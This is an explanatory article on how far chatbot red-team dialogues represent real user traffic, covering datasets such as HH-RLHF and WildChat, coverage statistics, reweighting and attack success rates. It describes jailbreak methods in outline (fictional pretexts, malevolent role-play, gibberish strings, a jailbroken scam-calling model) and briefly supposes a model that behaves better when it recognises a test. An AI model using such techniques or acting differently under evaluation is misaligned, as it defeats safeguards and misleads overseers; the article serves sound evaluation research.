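# How well red-team attacks on chatbots cover real-world use

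## Red-team dialogues, user logs and the meaning of coverage

Red teaming a chatbot means attacking it to find out how it fails. The attackers may be company staff, hired specialists, paid crowdworkers or another program, and they try to get output that the chatbot should withhold, such as dangerous instructions, abuse or private data. Developers use the findings to repair the system and to argue that it is fit for release. But most future users will want help with ordinary tasks, such as writing a letter or checking a fact, and the findings apply most directly to them when the attackers' conversations resemble theirs.

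In the first of two invented conversations, a tester tells a chatbot that she is writing a novel about a burglar and asks how the burglar opens a locked front door. The chatbot offers to describe how nervous he feels instead. She replies that her publisher has approved the scene and needs the method step by step, as dialogue. The chatbot refuses again, so she records a failed attempt and tries a new story.

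A tenant uploads his rental contract and asks how much notice he must give. The chatbot answers one month, but a clause on page nine requires two. He thanks the chatbot, sends his notice and then owes a month's rent on a flat he has already left.

Nothing in the tenant's conversation would trip a content filter. He had no hostile purpose, the subject was dull, and the chatbot produced no forbidden text. A red team could spend months testing scenarios with burglars and novelists, and fix every fault it found, without helping him.

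### The basic terms

A red-team dialogue is a conversation in which a person or program deliberately tries to make a chatbot misbehave. HH-RLHF, a collection that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022, contains many of them. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave some crowdworkers ordinary tasks and instructed others to probe the model for harmful responses. At each turn, these adversarial workers saw two candidate replies and continued the conversation from the more harmful one, whereas someone who wanted help with a letter would not choose the worse reply every time.

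A user log is a record of conversations that people held with a chatbot for their own purposes. Whether a conversation belongs in one depends more on why the person held it than on where it took place. *EduWild* (2026) examines chatbots that educators built during a training program, and its cleaned log holds 1,726 conversations. The intended audience held 900 of them, the chatbots' own authors 741, and other educators in the program 85. The researchers treated only the 900 as real use. If they had counted the whole log, 43% of the conversations would have been authors trying out their own chatbots.

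Deployment traffic is everything that users send to a released chatbot, and a user log is at best a sample of it. An interaction mode is a way a user can interact with the system: typed text, an uploaded document, an image, voice, or a connected tool such as a calendar. The tenant's mistake depended on an upload, so testers who could only type could not have reproduced his conversation as it happened.

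Coverage is the share of real use that has a close counterpart in the test data. It can be counted by conversations or by kinds of use, and the choice makes a large difference. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 conversations in a week: 600 requests for help with writing, 300 for facts, 60 about uploaded documents, 30 medical questions and 10 attempts to defeat its safeguards. A red team that has tested only medical questions and attacks on safeguards, even if it tested them well, covers two of the five kinds of use (40%) but 40 of the 1,000 conversations (4%), so publishing only the higher figure would make the testing look more complete than it was.

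Both figures also depend on how similar two conversations must be to count as a match. One researcher might match a question about ibuprofen with one about paracetamol while another might not, and they would get different coverage from the same data. Coverage also does not measure danger. Ten conversations in a thousand may contain most of the serious harm. A red team then has good reason to concentrate on those ten, but that does not justify describing the result as a test of all thousand.

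### Four parts of deployment traffic

Ordinary use is traffic in which the user is not trying to make the chatbot misbehave. It includes the tenant's conversation and most requests for help with homework, recipes and spreadsheet formulas.

Sensitive requests are a kind of ordinary use in which people with innocent intentions ask about subjects where a bad answer can do serious damage. For example, a carer asks about the highest safe dose of a painkiller, or a teenager asks what to do about a friend who talks of suicide. These requests need a separate count because red teams raise the same subjects for a different purpose, and a topic label alone may not distinguish a worried carer from a red-teamer.

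Misuse is the pursuit of a harmful end, and it need not involve a trick. If a fraudster asks a chatbot for a polite payment reminder on behalf of a supplier, the chatbot writes a good letter and breaks no rule that it could have recognised from the request.

Deliberate attacks target the safeguards themselves. A successful attack is usually called a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets the model to ignore its restrictions, often by assigning it a character who has none. Some attackers want the forbidden output and so are also misusing the system, while others are just curious or bored.

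A red team's dialogues may closely resemble one of these parts and barely resemble another. The burglar dialogue has a good deal in common with deliberate attacks. It shares some subject matter with misuse but little of the method, since the fraudster never had to argue with a refusal. It has nothing in common with the tenant's conversation except the chatbot. This mismatch can even lead developers to make the wrong repairs. A developer who blocked every question about painkillers would improve the red-team score but leave the carer without an answer.

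Real logs mix attacks with ordinary use. In WildChat, a public log of about a million conversations, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) found thousands of copies of jailbreak prompts that were circulating online. Researchers who want to study ordinary use must therefore remove the attacks first. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with the log's 478,498 English transcripts, dropped those that met an immediate refusal or were tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 from the remainder. This filter is sensible, and most of the immediate refusals followed invalid input. But it would also remove harmless questions that the chatbot immediately and wrongly refused, as well as conversations with adults who wanted explicit fiction and weren't attacking anything.

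### Two directions of the gap

Attack data and real use can fail to match in either direction. Real use may include conversations that the tests lack, as when a red team leaves out rental contracts like the tenant's. The missing conversations can be hostile as well as innocent. If a company's own staff test a chatbot politely before launch, they may never send the crude insults, pasted jailbreaks and hour-long arguments that strangers will send in the first week.

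Some tests may also have no counterpart in real use. A program can generate thousands of near-gibberish strings until one gets past a model's safeguards, but almost no one would type such a string on their own. In the invented week of traffic, suppose 150 of the red team's 200 dialogues relied on such strings and no user sent one. At most a quarter of the tests would then match anything users did.

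The other 150 tests may still be useful. WildChat contains copied jailbreaks, and a user can paste in seconds a technique that took a specialist days to discover. A test that matches nothing in current user logs may therefore match what users do next year, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they meet the failure now.

### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Checking either direction requires a record of what users do. The companies hold the fullest records and publish summaries of them. OpenAI, for instance, publishes regularly updated aggregates from a sample of ChatGPT messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026. The sample covers only Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts, which individuals generally manage themselves. Outsiders cannot match a red-team dialogue against aggregates, so researchers have relied heavily on two public logs that contain the actual conversations.

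| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Users, estimated from IP addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Average turns per conversation | 2.54 | 2.02 |
| Period | April 2023 to April 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Models | GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 | 25 models, chiefly Vicuna |
| Access | Free, no account | Free, no registration |

For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues put two free chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where programmers host demonstrations. Before starting, visitors had to accept an agreement on data collection and then confirm in a second window that the researchers might publish what they wrote. About 41% of the conversations had more than one turn, where a turn is one user message with its reply. The paper's running text also gives 1,009,245 conversations and an average of 2.52 turns, but the figures in the table above fit the 2,639,415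 turns that the researchers released.

The count of users is rough, because one person can appear under several addresses and several people can share one. Still, the log is broad for its time. Addresses in the United States account for 21.6%, in Russia for 15.6% and in China for 10%, and only 53% of turns are in English. The researchers acknowledge its biases. Hugging Face attracts people who work in computing, links on Reddit brought in members of particular forums, and anonymity may have drawn users who wanted to write things they would not write under an account.

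Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M from a demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot model, and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors could compare two models side by side. Visitors consented by accepting the terms of use. The researchers kept users interested by publishing rankings of the models, and they report that most users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest ones. This makes the log an imperfect sample of real-world use, because many users were testing the models, if only informally. A riddle meant to expose a weak model is closer to a red-team dialogue than to a request for help.

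The mix of models is also unusual, with one version of Vicuna accounting for 490,712 of the million conversations and GPT-4 for 7,304. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the log is highly repetitive. When Suh and Chang prepared it for their experiments, they started with 766,545 English conversations and kept 415,087 after removing duplicates, common templates and texts that also appeared in other collections.

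Both logs leave out the casual user of a mainstream product. The best evidence is *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), which compared WildChat with 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among people active on ten days or fewer in each service, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, and creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. Travel was more common in Copilot, at 3.2% against 0.6% in WildChat. WildChat's overall mix of tasks and subjects was closest to that of Copilot's heaviest users.

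Copilot is not a neutral benchmark either. It was developed alongside a search engine, and simple lookups made up around half of its tasks or more throughout the study. But the differences are too large to dismiss, and they are in the direction one would expect given who visits Hugging Face. Free research websites from 2023 and 2024 were also never where most people chatted. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* found that the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accounted for essentially all web traffic to chatbots in the countries it studied between February 2024 and March 2026. How well the research websites' logs represent current traffic needs to be measured directly.

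### Later releases and newer logs

WildChat's collectors continued until July 2025 and gathered about 4.8 million conversations. The public release, WildChat-4.8M, holds the 3,199,860 that remained after a filter for toxic content. It is larger than the original release but probably less useful for its size to anyone looking for attacks. The average conversation has shrunk to 1.61 turns. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge late spikes of near-identical prompts, for tasks such as translation, which look like software calling a free service. They ended their main analysis at September 2024 to avoid the worst of these spikes. Coverage computed on the full release would partly measure how closely red-team attacks resemble these automated prompts.

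*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects 142,808 conversations that users of the commercial chatbots ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public through share links, up to October 2025. The conversations average 4.62 turns and keep features that a plain text box lacks, such as source citations. The dataset includes only conversations that someone was willing to show to others. ChatGPT accounts for 102,740 of them and Claude for only 946.

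Consent may also change what people write, since they know that strangers will read their messages. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) makes this objection to WildChat and instead uses chat histories that users exported from their own accounts under European data protection law. Conversations in that collection average about six turns, nearly twice the average for a sample of heavy WildChat users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) uses donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and sorts them by OpenAI's list of topics so that readers can compare them with the company's global findings.

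MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, a public platform that pools seven existing collections of chat logs that users had agreed to share. Pooling widens the range of people and products but does not produce a neutral sample. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to tell WildChat from LMSYS-Chat-1M using only the users' messages, and it was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they matched the two logs on topic, task, type of follow-up and length, it was still right 74.9% of the time. They add that such a result cannot show which collection is representative.

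## What a red-team result can say about everyday use

Even if a developer had a perfect record of deployment traffic and knew exactly how the red team's dialogues differed from it, they still wouldn't know how much the difference mattered. A chatbot that fails in 2% of attacks might fail far more or far less often in everyday use. Inferring one rate from the other requires assumptions, which can be worked out with basic probability theory.

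Red teams measure how often a chatbot fails in their test conversations, but many readers of a safety report want to know how often it fails in everyday use. Let P be the probability distribution of conversations in deployment, and let Q be the distribution of the red team's test conversations. The harm indicator h is 1 if the chatbot fails in a conversation and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate in testing is E_Q[h], the average of h over Q, and the failure rate that users experience is E_P[h], the average of h over P.

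### What a clean result shows

Suppose a red team sends a chatbot 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely cited public set of attack prompts, and sees no failures. The true failure rate under Q might still be above zero. If the rate is p and the prompts are independent draws from Q, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^520, which drops to 5% when p reaches 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 conversations. A chatbot with a higher failure rate would pass all 520 tests less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 0.57% a 95% upper bound on E_Q[h].

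The upper bound on E_Q[h] does not limit E_P[h]. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July preprint from APIsec Research Labs, that all the failures could lie in a region that Q hardly ever samples but that makes up nearly all of P. For example, a chatbot might always refuse to help burglars but misread every rental contract. A red team that tests only burglar stories will find no failures, however many it tests. If a tenants' association then uses the chatbot to answer questions about contracts, nearly every conversation will fail. Testing a million more burglar stories would push the upper bound on E_Q[h] close to zero, but the tenants' conversations would fail just as often.

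The developer needs an assumption to infer P from Q. A natural one is that attackers try harder than anyone else, so a chatbot that withstands them will be safe with everyone. This is reasonable for forbidden content, because if specialists spend a week failing to get instructions for a nerve agent, someone asking for a cooking recipe is unlikely to get them by accident. But it is a poor assumption for the tenant's problem, because none of the attackers tried to make the chatbot misread a clause.

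Even with statistical methods for generalising from a benchmark, a red-team result still needs a link to everyday use. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the latter have larger margins of error because they must allow for the choice of questions. But that wider population still contains only questions like those in the benchmark, so results from 520 burglar stories can at best be generalised to other burglar stories.

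### Clustered prompts and single replies

Even as a bound on E_Q[h], 0.57% is often too optimistic, because red-team prompts tend to be variants of one another. A tester whose story about a novelist nearly works will try a screenwriter, then a game designer. A chatbot that refuses one of these will probably refuse the others, so the tenth variant adds much less information than the first.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. A ρ of 0 means the variants' results are uncorrelated, and a ρ of 1 means they always succeed or fail together. In Kaur's example, families of ten with a ρ of 0.1 have a design effect of 1.9. The 520 prompts then carry as much information as about 274 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.1%. With the same ρ and families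 of 25, the bound is roughly 1.9%. If ρ were 1, families of ten would leave only 52 independent tests and a bound of 5.6%. These are approximations, and Kaur recommends a model that represents the families directly.

In practice, ρ varies widely. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small model on maths problems built from templates and estimated ρ at 0.74. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. With ten templates, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the right score only 51% of the time. For programming tasks grouped by software project, ρ was only 0.037. Qiu did not test safety prompts, so a red team can't assume that either value of ρ applies to its own attack prompts.

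*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents break EU law, has 600 requests adapted from 60 originals and corrects its standard errors for this clustering. Such corrections can still fall short. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating intervals for clustered questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was accurate across sample sizes. When a red team finds no failures, every score is zero, and the formula in *EU-Agent-Bench* gives a standard error of zero, however few families the prompts come from. The team must then take ρ from another source, such as earlier tests in which some prompts failed.

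The developer also has to decide whether to count prompts or responses. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were bad. That rate matters more to users, because they receive individual responses.

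Sampling only one reply to each prompt can badly understate how many requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 plainly harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 replies were sampled for each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them.

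Finally, deployment is so large that a test set can miss failures even if P and Q are identical. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 conversations has a 95% chance of passing 520 independent tests, but would fail about 100 times in a million conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, tried to forecast such failures. The researchers estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a harmful output, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to a much larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so it accounts for the scale of deployment but not for any difference between P and Q.

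### Reweighting test results

If a red team knows how P and Q differ, it can correct for the difference. The derivation starts with the deployment failure rate and multiplies and divides each term by Q(x), the probability of conversation x in testing:

E_P[h] = Σ P(x)·h(x) = Σ Q(x)·(P(x)/Q(x))·h(x) = E_Q[h·P/Q]

The developer averages over the test conversations, weighting each one by P/Q. A conversation that is twice as common in deployment as in testing counts double, and one that is a thousand times rarer in deployment counts for a thousandth.

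An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that ordinary conversations make up 98% of a chatbot's traffic, sensitive requests 1.9% and attacks 0.1%. The red team's tests are 5% ordinary, 15% sensitive and 80% attacks. (Ordinary conversations here exclude sensitive ones, to keep the groups separate.)

| | Ordinary | Sensitive | Attack | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic (P) | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 100% |
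| Share of tests (Q) | 5% | 15% | 80% | 100% |
| Failure rate | 0.1% | 2% | 20% | |
| Weight (P/Q) | 19.6 | 0.127 | 0.00125 | |
| Failures per 100,000 tests | 5 | 300 | 16,000 | 16,305 |
| Failures per 100,000 deployed conversations | 98 | 38 | 20 | 156 |

The chatbot fails in 16.3% of tests and 0.156% of deployed conversations, so the test figure overstates the failure rate users experience by a factor of about a hundred. Attacks cause 98% of failures in testing but only 13% in deployment, where ordinary use causes about 63%. If the developer halves the failure rate under attack, the test average nearly halves, to 8.3%, but the deployment rate falls only from 0.156% to 0.146%.

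Researchers sometimes apply a test failure rate directly to deployment. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the average failure rate on 90 test prompts by the expected number of queries to estimate the number of incidents. This works if the average user's prompt is as likely to cause a failure as the average test prompt. In the invented example, the same method would predict 163,000 failures in a million conversations, when the true expected number is 1,560.

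Reweighting would fix this on average, but a single set of tests can still give a bad estimate. If the red team runs 1,000 tests, only 50 are ordinary, and there is a 95% chance that none of those 50 fails. The reweighted estimate would then leave out the largest source of deployed failures and come to about 0.058%, assuming the other groups fail at their expected rates. If one ordinary test did fail, its weight of 19.6 would push the estimate to about 2%. The team would almost never get close to the true rate of 0.156%. To do so reliably, it would need to run many more ordinary conversations, which are the ones a red team is least interested in running.

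Reweighting fails if there are no ordinary tests. Q is then zero for 98% of the traffic, so P/Q is undefined there and the average over tests leaves those conversations out. The sensitive and attack tests still contribute 0.058 percentage points to the deployment rate, but the ordinary failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The deployment rate could therefore be anything from 0.058% to about 98%, and running more attacks would not narrow that range.

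The table also relies on each group failing at the same rate in testing as in deployment. These rates may differ even when the group labels match. A red-teamer who pretends to be a carer and asks about painkillers may phrase the question differently from a real carer, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. It would therefore be safest to apply the formula to each conversation separately, but nobody can calculate the probability that a user will write a particular message.

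Angell and colleagues avoid this problem because they reweight a model's replies to a fixed prompt. They alter the model to make it less safe, sample replies from the altered version, and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, both of which they can compute. They can also mix some of the original model into the altered one so that every reply the original could give remains possible. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. A red team that wants to apply the same mathematics to users has to estimate P from logs, and the logs' biases will affect the estimate.

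### The case for unrepresentative tests

A developer could avoid reweighting by drawing test conversations at random from real traffic, but the sample would contain almost none of the conversations a red team is looking for. In the invented example, an average of one in 1,000 random conversations is an attack, and one in 5,000 is a successful attack. The red team's 1,000 tests produce about 160 successful attacks. To find as many in random traffic, the developer would have to examine about 800,000 conversations.

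Successful attacks may also do more damage than other failures. If each did 100 times as much, the 13% of failures in deployment that come from attacks would cause about 94% of the damage.

The Microsoft AI Red Team, which had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024, defends this kind of targeted testing in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The paper's third lesson is that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, which makes models easy to compare, but it can only measure kinds of harm that someone has already defined. Red-teamers can look for new kinds of harm and for risks specific to a product. In one operation, the team jailbroke a model, gave it advice on persuasion and connected it to speech software to show that it could run a telephone scam from start to finish.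 Showing that such a scam was possible did not require a representative sample of calls. Once a red team has found a new kind of harm, others can build a benchmark to measure it.

The same document supports testing more than attacks. Its sixth lesson covers users who trigger harmful content without meaning to. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that this is probably worse than an attacker getting the same content on purpose, and that most safety research overlooks it. They have played distressed users in long conversations, and they have sent an image generator prompts such as "a secretary" and "a boss" 50 times each to see which genders it chose. Red teams can choose unusual tests and still include ordinary users among them.

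Some researchers want to find severe failures and also estimate how probable they are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red teaming doesn't estimate this probability, while random testing finds too few severe failures to estimate it precisely. Their method generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, and generates more prompts near them. It repeats this with stricter thresholds, then multiplies the shares of prompts that pass each threshold to estimate the probability. If one prompt in ten passes each of three thresholds, the estimate is one in a thousand. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) similarly direct more of their sampling to unfinished replies that look likely to end in a rare failure.

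These methods make rare failures easier to measure, but someone still has to choose the distribution. Eshra and colleagues build theirs from another model's vocabulary and use it to study replies that run on too long or repeat themselves. They warn that their probabilities are not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

### Comparing attack success rates

Red teams often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a scoring rule counts as having produced harmful output. This rate does not describe everyday use, and it may not be a sound basis for ranking two chatbots or two attack methods either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) argues that published comparisons often fail to support such rankings. For a comparison to be meaningful, the rates must estimate quantities that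 it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and the tests must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

Their main example of incoherence is an earlier comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, which had success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers who ran it gave the higher-scoring attack 392 responses to each harmful request and the other attack only one. For the higher-scoring attack, they counted a success if the response that looked most harmful passed the judge. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so most of the apparent advantage could have come from extra attempts.

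Chouldechova and colleagues tested how well repetition works without a jailbreak. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study to a small Llama 2 model and sampled 50 replies to each, at a setting that makes replies more varied. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 88%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a new jailbreak should beat plain repetition before anyone calls it effective.

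Measurements can be wrong even if both sides get the same number of attempts. Some of the 160 requests were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found one clear violation among ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. A chatbot that answered the other nine might be behaving properly.

Judges, whether people or programs, also make mistakes, and may make more with some chatbots than with others. If a judge catches a share T of real failures and wrongly flags a share F of safe replies, the expected measured success rate is T·α + F·(1 − α), where α is the true rate. In one of the paper's examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge wrongly flags more safe replies from the first system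 and misses more failures from the second.

By the same formula, a judge's errors distort the measured failure rate more when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags only 1% of safe replies. These errors would only slightly change the 16.3% average in the invented tests. But in deployment traffic with a true failure rate of 0.156%, the measured rate would be about 1.14%, more than seven times too high, and most of the reported failures would be false alarms.

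These objections do not apply to every use of red teaming. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt exercises that serve as an "existence proof", where the team wants examples of what can go wrong and makes no claim about rates. They recommend that anyone who wants to compare rates first specify the distribution of attack goals, the attacker's resources and what counts as success. In effect, the tester must choose a P for attackers. Matching that P to real attacks is a separate problem from matching ordinary traffic. Kaur's comparison of two benchmarks with LMSYS-Chat-1M mainly concerned ordinary use, and Kaur makes no claim about how close those benchmarks are to real attacks.

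### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

Kaur raises a different objection, that a high attack success rate may be very weak evidence about whether a model is safe. Suppose a developer is trying to decide whether a model fails on 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts. A run of 520 prompts with no failures has a 59% chance of happening at the higher rate and a 77% chance at the lower one, so it shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would shift the odds by a factor of nearly 14.

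The harm rates in the preprint are assumptions, mostly based on published estimates. Kaur uses 8% for common harms, 2.5% for less common ones, 0.3% for rare ones and 1% for a frontier model, and usually assumes that the safer model fails half as often. If two models had harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, comparing them on AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect the difference 22.6% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 3,679 prompts per model. Kaur calls the assumed rates "defensible rather than authoritative" and puts more trust in the broad conclusion that existing benchmarks are large enough for harms at around 1% but far too small for harms at around 0.01%.

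Kaur's preprint compares an assumed failure rate of 1% with a rate of 0.5%. On average, 520 prompts would produce about five failures at the 1% rate and between two and three at the 0.5% rate, so a clean run and a single failure both favour the lower rate. Kaur calculates that the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as the single failure. At an assumed rate of 0.1%, a single failure counts against the model and carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean run.

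Skilled red-teamers can get strong evidence from far fewer trials. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold, because the campaign fails against 90% of safe models but only 10% of unsafe ones. If a second campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five independent failures would raise the odds by a factor of only 7.6. If a third succeeds against 90% of both kinds, its failure would be no evidence of safety. A report that gave only the success rate against unsafe models would make all three campaigns look equally informative.

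Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and real ones are hard to get. To measure how often it succeeds against unsafe and safe models, a red team needs one model that it knows to be unsafe and another that everyone agrees is acceptable, which is harder to find. A whole campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because an expert chooses each prompt based on earlier replies. Repeating the trial means starting again with a different operator or a fresh random seed. If a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, the campaign will be less informative about that model than the results from the known unsafe model suggest.

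The argument is a persuasive reason to report more than a success rate. Under it, tests can look nothing like real conversations as long as they separate safe models from unsafe ones, but whether they do depends on what "unsafe" means. If the unsafe reference model gives away instructions for weapons, a good attack campaign may identify it quickly. If it instead misreads rental contracts, the same campaign will succeed about as often as it does against a model that reads them correctly, so the result will be no evidence of how well a model handles a tenant's contract.

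## How red-team exercises shape the conversations they produce

The organiser of a red-team exercise decides whom to invite, what to ask of them, how long to give them and what to reward. These decisions affect what people type, so two red teams can attack the same chatbot and produce very different conversations.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) draws on 26 interviews and visits to three public events. It describes the usual exercise as gathering a group of critical thinkers, giving them access to the system, inviting them to elicit undesirable behaviour, and using the results to fix the system and test later ones. But people in the field use "adversarial" to mean either malicious behaviour, such as breaking the law, or any test under extreme or unexpected conditions, including a test of accuracy. An organiser who has the narrow sense in mind will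 collect stories about burglars, while one who has the broad sense in mind might let a tester upload a rental contract to see whether the chatbot reads it accurately.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic's first large red-team exercise is old but unusually well documented. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the collection of 38,961 attacks, which Anthropic released as part of HH-RLHF. The collection ended in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, so most of the workers who wrote the attacks had probably used chatbots far less than people have today.

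All 324 workers were based in the United States. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, supplied 307 of them, and the freelance site Upwork supplied the other 17. Of the 115 who answered a survey about their backgrounds, none reported being under 25 and only two gave an age of 65 or over. About two-thirds had a degree, compared with a third of Americans. Too few workers answered for the survey to describe the whole group, but it suggests that hardly any students or pensioners took part.

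Ganguli and colleagues asked the workers to make the assistant "behave badly" and say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They gave the workers a short list of sample topics and asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stay on one topic per conversation. The workers also had to write a short description of each attack before starting it.

These rules exclude a lot of everyday conversation. A worker who has written down a plan knows what she wants from the chatbot, unlike the tenant with the rental contract, who had no idea that page nine mattered. Under the one-topic rule, a conversation can't start with recipes and drift into a question about an eating disorder. The profanity rule also makes the attacks less like some real hostility, since someone angry with a chatbot may swear at it.

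The researchers encouraged workers to attack only on subjects they could tolerate, which may have steered them away from the most distressing material. When reviewers labelled a random sample of 1,000 attacks by topic, the most common labels were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent misconduct such as lying, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism came up less often. Nobody tested whether the advice caused this, and an instruction to seek "obnoxious, offensive" replies would have pushed workers in the same direction.

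Ganguli and colleagues had good reasons to make workers choose the more harmful of two replies at each turn. This method gave them twice as many chances to catch a failure and produced pairs of replies that could train a model to recognise harm. But it also made the conversations more harmful than a user's would be. Suppose each reply has an independent 10% chance of being harmful. Over four turns, a user who gets one reply per turn has a 34% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply, while a worker who gets two has a 57% chance.

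The choices also accumulate, because the model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far. By the fourth turn, a worker has chosen the worse reply three times. If the chatbot had picked at random from the same pairs, a user sending identical messages would have had a one in eight chance of reaching the same point. The dialogues are therefore better evidence of how bad a conversation can get than of how often that happens.

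The researchers asked for four turns but didn't strictly enforce it, and most conversations lasted between one and four. These lengths are fairly realistic, since conversations in WildChat average 2.54 turns. But because of the four-turn norm, the collection has few long conversations, such as those in which a user returns to the same worry for an hour or overcomes a chatbot's refusals over 30 messages.

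### Pay and prolific workers

Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so those who worked faster earned more per hour. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers responded by filling in templates, such as "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y". With ten groups of people and 26 letters, that one template yields 260 attacks. The Upwork workers earned $20 an hour, so they had less reason to hurry.

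In the dataset from Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, or more than 600 each. The rest averaged fewer than 30. If one of the prolific workers preferred insults or never thought to ask about medicine, that would affect hundreds of attacks. Ganguli and colleagues checked whether differences between workers had distorted their comparisons of models, and the main results held. This supports their findings about which models were harder to attack, but it doesn't make the attacks more varied.

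Workers didn't know which of several models they were attacking, but almost half of the attacks in the collection (17,739) went to one model because Anthropic needed training data from it. An attacker's second message depends on the model's first reply, so much of the dataset reflects how that experimental model from 2022 responded.

The success scores depend on who gave them. Workers rated their own attacks from 0 to 4 and reported success about 35% of the time. Three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the transcripts and often disagreed with the workers and with one another. Agreement among the four raters was 0.32, where 1 is perfect, or 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. The researchers had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so workers could pursue whatever they found objectionable.

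### Attacks the crowdworkers missed

Ganguli and colleagues admit that their data are incomplete. The models were trained partly on Python code, yet the researchers saw no attack that asked for a malicious program. They suggest that more expert attackers might have thought of it. The researchers could also have mentioned code in the instructions, but they kept these open to encourage creativity and were unsure how specific to be. Mentioning code would have filled that gap, but it might have kept participants from trying attacks that the researchers had not anticipated.

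Anthropic staff, attacking the models informally, found a method that is missing from the dataset of 38,961 attacks. They asked a model to play a malevolent character, for instance by entering "4chan mode", named after a web forum notorious for abuse, and it produced offensive text. Many of the jailbreaks that users later copied from one another rely on the same method.

The researchers also couldn't tell whether workers who asked for instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine knew enough chemistry to judge the answers. A worker might have recorded a success for a recipe that wouldn't work. The researchers note that they tested only an open-ended assistant, so their results don't cover other uses of language models, such as text completion.

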